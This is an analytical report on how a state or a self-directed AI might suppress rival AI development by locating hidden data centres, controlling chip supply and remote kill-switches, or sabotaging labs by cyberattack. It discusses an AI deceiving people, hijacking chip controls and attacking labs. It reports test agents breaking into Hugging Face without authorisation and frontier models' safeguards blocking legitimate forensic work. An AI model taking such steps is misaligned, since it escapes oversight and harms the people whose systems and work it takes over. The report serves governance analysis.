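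A utility can easily notice a steady load of 13 MW but would find it hard to identify as AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount according to the original source. The United States alone also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, as well as smelters, paper mills and other plants that run around the clock. A search for loads as small as 100 kilowatts, about what 100 H100s draw, would have to sort through millions of American commercial customers. It would also need the utilities' records, which would not show a site with its own generators.

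All this electricity ends up as heat. Epoch AI uses thermal images taken by drones to help tell when a known data centre has started operating, but such images are less useful for finding a hidden one. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s on the seabed, at a depth of about 35 metres, might warm the surface of calm water by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, which a satellite could detect. In currents faster than about 0.17 metres per second, which most open coasts have, the warming would be indistinguishable from the sea's natural variation.

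The transformers at such a site would also hum. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the sound from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But a country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so whoever placed the microphone would probably have to trespass. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so the searcher would need sonar to confirm the source. Vibration sensors on land can detect underground activity that cameras can't see, but only if someone has placed them near a site already under suspicion.

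Teague and colleagues nonetheless consider the seabed a poor hiding place, because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Ships servicing an underwater site that often would probably attract attention. Teague's team thinks a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to hide in, since staff and equipment can come and go without seeming unusual.

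### Informants, inspectors and signals from chips

A person who works at a hidden site can reveal it, whatever its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site has fewer employees who could reveal it, and a project whose AI did most of the research would need even fewer.

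Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips, whatever its scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart, who work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread a training run over many sites. Six of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, add "challenge inspections", in which inspectors demand entry to a place they suspect.

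Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme for locating chips in which each chip answers messages from servers around the world and signs its answers with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server sending its message can be at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. The method locates a single chip as easily as a large cluster.

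But location verification works only for chips that have the feature and are connected to a network. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, and warn that fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of AI chips.

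### How small a site matters

Whether these methods are good enough depends on how much compute a rival needs. Four of the eight treaty proposals give some idea of the range, with limits on a training run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table applies the formula for training compute from the first section, again with 10^15 operations per second for each H100 and 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Power | What shows outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
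|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large cooling plant, generators, substation | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like a supermarket's | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A container with air conditioning | 290 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |

If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the suppressor can concentrate on sites with around 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, a container in a car park could train the model in under ten months, and methods that rely on a building's appearance or power use would not detect it. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling, so the suppressor would have to look for smaller sites over time.

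Deliberate concealment makes even the upper rows less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that their owners are trying to hide. They suggest that the largest hidden cluster could hold roughly a million chips at most, because further research could probably trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner. However, this limit assumes that the known owners are hiding nothing. A government or a large company could move chips from its recorded stock to an unrecorded building without changing the ownership figures.

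### The difficulty of finding all of them

Suppose that 20 hidden projects exist and that the suppressor has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If the suppressor had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 20 projects, it would miss one on average. For a 90 per cent chance of finding all 20, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each. If there were 100 projects, one for each of the 13 MW sites above, a 95 per cent chance of finding each would give it less than a 1 per cent chance of finding them all.

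In practice, the results would be correlated, because rivals that hide in similar ways will tend to escape together. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that all 20 projects use concealment that the suppressor cannot penetrate, and otherwise a 99 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding any particular project is still about 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all 20 rises to 0.96 × 0.99^20, or about 79 per cent. However, the suppressor now also has a 4 per cent chance of finding none of them, which would be practically impossible if the results were independent.

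The suppressor will find fewer rival projects if its search methods tend to miss the same sites. Two independent methods that each find 80 per cent of sites will together find 96 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, so that a building that looks normal may still be detected through its electricity use. But a data centre in a mine with its own generator evades both methods, so the second adds little against a rival that careful.

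The suppressor also would not know that there were 20 projects. After finding 19, it could not tell from the search alone whether any were left, which matters if it wants to prevent rival development rather than delay it.

### Searching without permission

Most of these methods assume that the inspected country has agreed to cooperate. Inspectors need permission to enter, power monitoring needs the utilities' help, and location reports need chip designers to build the feature in. Koopmanschap and Barten class satellite surveillance as something a state can do alone, while aircraft need access to the airspace. Baker and colleagues describe only one of their six layers, national intelligence, as possibly feasible without the other side's consent, and they consider its effectiveness unclear.

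A treaty also makes a refusal informative. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a country denies access it has promised, as happens with nuclear weapons. Without that promise, it is normal for a company or government to keep strangers out of its data centres, so the suppressor learns nothing from a refusal.

A state trying to stop rival projects could use its satellites, spies and authority over domestic companies. A cloud company would know its own customers but have no right to inspect its competitors' buildings. An AI acting for itself would have no inspection rights, though it could search far more material than people can. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find and read building permits in local government databases. A much more capable system might read all such records worldwide and compare them with shipping data, job advertisements, intercepted messages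 and satellite images.

The AI system might also gain access to the networks of utilities, cloud companies or chip sellers, and so see records that a treaty inspector would have to request. This would help most with small sites. A container with 100 H100s looks unremarkable, but buying the chips and paying for the electricity would leave records.

An AI cannot detect a signal that never leaves the building, no matter how much data it has or how fast it reads. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the internal network. The little that goes outside, such as data downloads, stops if the operator disconnects the site. An AI could not order chip designers to add tracking features or demand to inspect a factory. To confirm a suspicion, it would often need a person or a machine close to the site, which means hiring, deceiving or persuading someone.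 Each attempt could expose the search, and a rival that learned of it could move its chips or ask its government for protection.

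## Cutting off the supply of AI chips

A suppressor that could not find every rival project might try to deny them all computing power. Advanced AI chips depend on equipment and parts from a handful of companies, so a suppressor that controlled one of these companies could stop new chips from reaching even the rivals it had not found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes this supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. The paper contains a draft treaty for a coalition of governments led by the United States and China. A single government, or an AI acting for itself, would have to gain similar control against other governments' wishes.

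### From lithography to finished servers

Nvidia designs most AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. Manufacturing begins with lithography, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Manufacturers without them can use older machines and pattern the same layer several times, which adds steps and usually raises the cost.

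The next stage, fabrication, turns patterned wafers into logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. They think only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

A logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. The main suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging then joins the logic chip and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this, and specialist assembly and testing companies do some of the rest. Contract manufacturers then build the chips into servers with power supplies, cooling and network connections. Server assembly is probably the easiest step to replace, because it relies on skills common in the electronics industry.

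Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned all existing chips and the factories behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a superintelligence project. They do not break this down by step, but China's attempt to make HBM gives some idea of how long one step can take. The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024. Nearly two years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company could make HBM in volume. The Chinese company CXMT was reportedly in early trial production. It was already the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, with 9.5 per cent of global DRAM revenue.

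CXMT also has no EUV machines. It says it has made memory chips with features of about 12 nanometres by patterning layers four times. EUV lithography is likely to take longer to replace than HBM, because three companies already sell advanced HBM and only one has ever sold an EUV machine.

### Chips that already exist

A halt to production would leave all existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues argue that new chips will not soon make the old ones unimportant, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, however small a share of the world's total they become.

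If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 − f)^t

The 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s give a rough idea of f. If each interruption had meant the permanent loss of one chip, the annual loss would be about 17 per cent. The true rate should be lower, because software and network faults can also cause interruptions, and a restart often fixes the problem. If half of the interruptions had each meant the loss of a chip, the rate would be about 9 per cent. The table also includes a more optimistic rate of 3 per cent.

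| Chips lost each year | Time until half are gone | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 7.3 years | 62% | 39% |
| 17% | 3.7 years | 39% | 16% |

Even if 17 per cent failed each year, about 3 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still work a decade later, enough for 30 clusters of 100,000. The real failure rate would not stay constant and might rise as chips aged. But owners who could not buy replacements would take better care of the chips they had and use broken servers for parts.

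Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Owners often replace them because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, a reason that would disappear if production stopped. Older chips also remain useful for a long time. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) cites a count by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Nvidia had already launched its successor, Blackwell.

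Better algorithms could more than make up for chip failures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, losing 9 per cent of their chips a year would hardly slow rivals down. A halt in chip production would therefore have to be combined with control over existing chips or over research, and the draft treaty includes both.

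### What export controls on China have achieved

The closest real test of a chip cut-off began in 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It has also restricted exports of the equipment for making them. The controls are meant to hold back one country while AI development continues elsewhere, which is a much narrower aim than a suppressor would have.

According to Asianet Newsable, China and Hong Kong's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. This fall exaggerates the effect of export controls, because Nvidia's sales to the rest of the world were growing very fast. Its sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, partly because it designed weaker chips that complied with the rules.

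Shortages inside China provide better evidence. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies raised the prices of AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent in two months because HBM was scarce. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator card rose to more than 250,000 yuan, about 37,000 dollars. HBM is scarce worldwide, so export controls explain only part of the increase. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

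However, the controls have not stopped China from building frontier-scale projects. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei has moved the launch of its next flagship chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take over most of China's AI chip market. American and Chinese models are seven months apart, and nobody can observe what that gap would have been without the controls, but the controls have clearly delayed China at most.

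Chinese developers have also found ways around the rules. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad. A Reuters source cited by CNews said that Chinese companies had also been obtaining advanced high-bandwidth memory from all three major suppliers through the grey market since December 2024, at higher prices.

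For several years, it appeared to be legal for Chinese companies to rent computing power from AI chips in other countries. An October 2023 rule barred the export of chips to third countries for Chinese companies, but did not expressly mention chips whose computing power those companies only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to China.

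The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, released a rule in November 2026 to close this gap, but also claimed that the 2023 rule had already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. This is about 760 H100s, at 15,824 points each. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them in this way. According to Indian Express, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

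The United States loosened its limits on direct sales to China in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on exports at half the number of chips sold to American customers. But in November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that these sales had brought in 2.4 billion dollars in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

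By then, China was itself limiting imports because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This is more than half the number of H100-equivalents that Chinese customers are known to have bought. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the American bans had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that American officials then allowed the sales partly in the hope of slowing China's drive for independence. A suppressor that cut off chips would risk spurring any rival with enough money and engineers to build its own supply chain, unless it also cut off the equipment and components.

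### The draft treaty's plan for full control

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that sets out what control over all AI chips might involve. The treaty is meant to stop everyone, including its two leading members, from building superintelligence. Most large-scale AI computing would continue, but only at sites that inspectors could monitor.

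| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ban on training new models | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Approval and monitoring of training | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Largest group of chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents, about 500,000 dollars in 2025 |
| Time to find, list and consolidate larger groups | 120 days |
| Updates to each country's register | At least every 90 days |
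| Notice before moving registered chips | At least 14 days |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered group of chips could therefore train a small model quickly, but training a banned one would be impractical. The ban would apply to models that developers already build, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

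Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could hide good chips by reporting them as faulty.

The treaty would also cover new chips. Inspectors would track them from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would need approval from the United States and China to buy manufacturing equipment, because a factory can supply a project for many years after its owner leaves the treaty. The two governments could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Members would ban research into better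 AI chips, better manufacturing methods, and more efficient algorithms.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They think inspectors could not easily enforce the limit of 16 chips, since sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A suppressor would have to achieve similar coverage without many of the treaty's legal powers.

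### Location checks and remote disabling

Some proposals would build part of this control into the chips. Location checks based on response times might reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had ended up in China, but not that a data centre in Malaysia was renting its chips to a Chinese company.

Other devices could restrict what a chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit next to an AI chip, record samples of its memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A simpler option is to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with chips outside the group. These chips could still run a finished language model but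 would be little use in a large training run spread over many groups.

The draft treaty also allows for mechanisms that would let its American and Chinese leadership switch off chips remotely when inspectors could not confirm how their owners were using them. An owner could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip. A chip that needed regular permission to keep working would stop when disconnected, but its owner would have a strong reason to disable that requirement. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that owners could refuse to install new firmware, the software built into the chip.

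They cite an estimate that mechanisms secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after it was published. They hope engineers could add such mechanisms to old chips within one or two years if someone was already tracking the chips. A suppressor would therefore have to find existing chips before it could lock them. New chips could come with locks from the factory, but a rival's own manufacturers would have no reason to install them.

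A working lock would also make its controller very powerful. A government that could disable most of the world's AI chips would not need to raid data centres, and an AI that took over the system would gain the same power. But if the suppressor's own chips had the lock, anyone else who obtained the keys could switch off the suppressor.

### The suppressor's own need for chips

A suppressor would also need new chips to replace those that fail and to grow. Suppose it has 2 million chips, its rivals have 18 million, and 9 per cent of all chips fail each year. If it stopped all production, after six years it would have 1.1 million chips and its rivals would have 10.2 million, still nine times as many. If it instead kept the factories running and took 2 million new chips a year while its rivals got none, after six years it would have 10.7 million, slightly more than its rivals.

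Destroying TSMC's factories could even disadvantage an American suppressor. The United States relies on TSMC for its most advanced AI chips, while China has at least part of its own supply chain. Huawei's chips are weaker and scarce, but they would make up a much larger share of new production if TSMC's output disappeared.

Factories that were seized rather than destroyed might still stop running. They rely on skilled staff and on machines, spare parts and materials from many countries, whose governments could refuse to supply the new owner. China has already threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had previously banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, and that its suspension of the ban was due to expire in late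 November 2026.

A suppressor could build its own supply chain instead, but this would take years and be hard to hide. Meanwhile, rivals could keep buying chips from the existing factories. Advanced robots might speed up construction, but the AI designing and directing them would at first run on chips from those factories.

A government with authority over the chip designers has the easier option of deciding who gets their chips. The American rules on H200 sales already did this on a small scale by capping shipments to China and barring exports that would reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. An AI acting for itself would lack this authority, so it would have to influence the officials and executives who allocate chips, or buy chips through a company it controlled.

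Destroying the factories would make more sense for a suppressor that already had enough chips for its purposes and could improve its software much faster than its rivals. It would give up new chips to deny them to everyone else. Its rivals would still have the chips they had already bought, so it would need another way to stop them from using those.

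## Disabling laboratories by cyberattack

A cyberattack could stop rivals from using chips they already own without anyone entering their buildings. It may suit an AI acting for itself better than most other methods, because it requires no army, territory or legal authority. Tests from 2026 suggest that AI systems can break into some well-protected networks, but there is much less evidence that an attack could keep a laboratory from recovering.

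### What a campaign would have to achieve

An attacker would have to know that a project exists and reach the computers it depends on. A developer may keep its code, training runs and backups in separate places with separate controls, and breaking into its email would not stop work on any of them.

Once inside, the attacker would have to do lasting damage, which is harder than it sounds because developers expect large training runs to fail often. They regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one when something breaks. Meta completed its Llama 3 run despite 419 interruptions. An attack that only crashed a run would erase only the work done since the last checkpoint. To do more harm, the attacker would have to destroy the checkpoints, backups and research code, damage the equipment, or interfere so subtly that the developer trained a worse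 model without knowing why.

Subtle interference takes time, so the attacker would have to stay hidden. Secrecy matters even more against many rivals, because the first to notice could warn the others, who could then disconnect their systems. If each of 20 rivals independently had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the intruders before the attack began, the chance that none noticed would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

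The attacker would also have to prevent recovery. If each successful attack costs a rival D months of work, and the attacker succeeds once every T months, the rival's average pace falls to

1 − D/T

of its normal pace. A yearly attack that cost three months each time would leave the rival working at 75 per cent of its normal speed. To stop it completely, the attacker would have to succeed again before each recovery was complete, against a developer that had learned from the previous attack.

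A delay might still be valuable. While rivals spent three months rebuilding, a leader whose research had become ten times faster would make as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. It could use that time to develop other ways of stopping them.

### Tests on simulated networks

Much of the public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to take them over. In these tests, people choose the target and the model then attacks it without human help.

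The Last Ones, a cyber test range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Such systems run physical equipment, including power and cooling in data centres.

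A much harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

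| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
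| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Money would hardly limit attacks of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind the two earlier ranges, compared seven models and found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor brought a similar gain each time, with no plateau. A suppressor with a large stock of chips could therefore probably do better than the models in these tests.

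Its targets would probably be harder too. The two earlier ranges were small, weakly defended networks that the models could already access. They had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

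AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more cautious about what they mean for real targets. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Both views can be right, because the models may be able to do more than the test required, while many real networks are better defended. But Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many company networks.

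The tests mainly measure whether an AI can reach its target and take control. In Zero Energy, success meant gaining administrative control of the simulated company's research systems. The models did not have to destroy the research, hide from people looking for them, or get back in after the company rebuilt its network.

OpenAI has reached similar conclusions about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

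*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52 per cent for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every run, while Sol succeeded in none. If both results hold more widely, AI has recently become much better at breaking into systems without becoming much better at avoiding detection.

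### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). Over a weekend, they took many thousands of actions, stole login credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

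The incident is evidence that AI agents can break into a real AI company's systems. People had given the agents a test to solve, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. A suppressor might not need a human to order an attack either.

The incident shows much less about whether the agents could have disabled Hugging Face, because they were not trying to. Fortune quotes an employee who helped investigate as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The incident also did not test the defences of a frontier laboratory, which may differ from those of a company whose business is to accept and process files from outsiders.

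The agents also failed to stay hidden. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from an AI system it used to sort its security alerts. Its staff then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. AI tools also helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the data contained real attack material. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own hardware. A rival that relied on the suppressor's AI for its defence would be in a worse position, because the suppressor could cut off access when it attacked.

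When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly addressed its models' role five days later. A suppressor would have no reason to identify itself. Its anonymity might delay retaliation but could also lead the victim to blame someone else.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known cyberattack to sabotage a protected programme. This malicious software, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet got into the plant's control network even though the network had no direct connection to the internet. It then broke centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

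The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. It concluded in 2010 that Iran had probably replaced about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In a 2011 update, it judged that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from growing.

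Experts disagree about how much time Iran lost. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, while sceptics inside and outside the government pointed to Iran's recovery. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive. She thought the attack might even have benefited Iran overall, partly because it made Iran more careful about security. They disagree partly about what to measure, since a plant can lose machines, expand more slowly and still produce more uranium than the year before. Nobody can observe how quickly Iran would have expanded without the attack.

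Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly to avoid discovery. He doubted that destroying them all together would have caused a longer delay, because Iran could already mass-produce them. A suppressor attacking an AI laboratory would face the same choice between doing more damage and remaining hidden.

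An AI developer might recover from lost files faster than Iran recovered from lost centrifuges, because copying a file is quicker than building a machine. Recovering from damaged chips could take much longer, because most AI developers depend on a few foreign chip manufacturers, whereas Iran made its own centrifuges. An attack that ruined chips would therefore be much more serious if the suppressor had also cut off the supply of new ones.

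A delay of a few months may matter more in AI than in uranium enrichment, because the leading language model has typically kept first place for only about seven weeks. But Stuxnet took years to develop and was aimed mainly at one plant. An attacker trying to stop all rival AI development would have to prepare for many laboratories with different equipment, software and staff. AI could shorten that preparation, but the attacker would still need accurate information about each target.

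### Copies, isolation and rebuilding

A model's weights, its adjustable values, take up little space. One trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, need 2 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. A developer could keep one copy in a safe and others in different countries. Training data and the extra information needed to resume an unfinished run take up more space, but a well-funded developer could store these offline too.

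Such copies become outdated, so a laboratory that made one each month could lose up to a month of work. An intruder with long-standing access might also have corrupted the files before anyone copied them, and the laboratory would then have to return to an older copy that it trusted. Keeping several generations of backups and testing them regularly would limit the loss. The NCSC already advises organisations to maintain tested backups.

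A developer could also disconnect its training cluster from outside networks. Stuxnet shows that this does not guarantee safety, since people still carry equipment and software into isolated buildings. But isolation would make it harder for an attacker to monitor the attack software or adapt when something went wrong. It would also inconvenience the developer, because staff could not easily use outside services and a training run spread over several sites would need secure links between them.

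If an attack succeeded anyway, the staff could wipe the machines, reinstall the software from trusted copies and start again. They would still know which methods had worked. Recovery could take weeks or months, but the chips would then be ready for use. A developer that suspected hidden changes in its chips' built-in software might need much longer, because it would have to check or replace the hardware.

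### Defenders with AI of their own

AI can also help a laboratory find weaknesses before an attacker does. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to examine a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders have the advantage of full access to their systems and can repair the flaws they find, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

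Defenders without access to the best models are only months behind. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the NCSC estimates open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and that models comparable to Astra could be openly available during 2027. In 2025, AISI put the gap in cyber capability at six to ten months. AISI cautions that its newer, narrower estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another frontier developer could be much closer to the leader than open-weight models are.

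A lead in months implies a rough difference in ability. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured by the time human experts need, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In February 2026, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a seven-week lead would let the attacker's model handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rivals' models could, and a six-month lead about 2.4 times as long. If the leader's progress became ten times faster and it kept the speed-up to itself for six months, the factor would be nearly 7,000. That figure extends the trend far beyond anything AISI has measured, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the trend by May.

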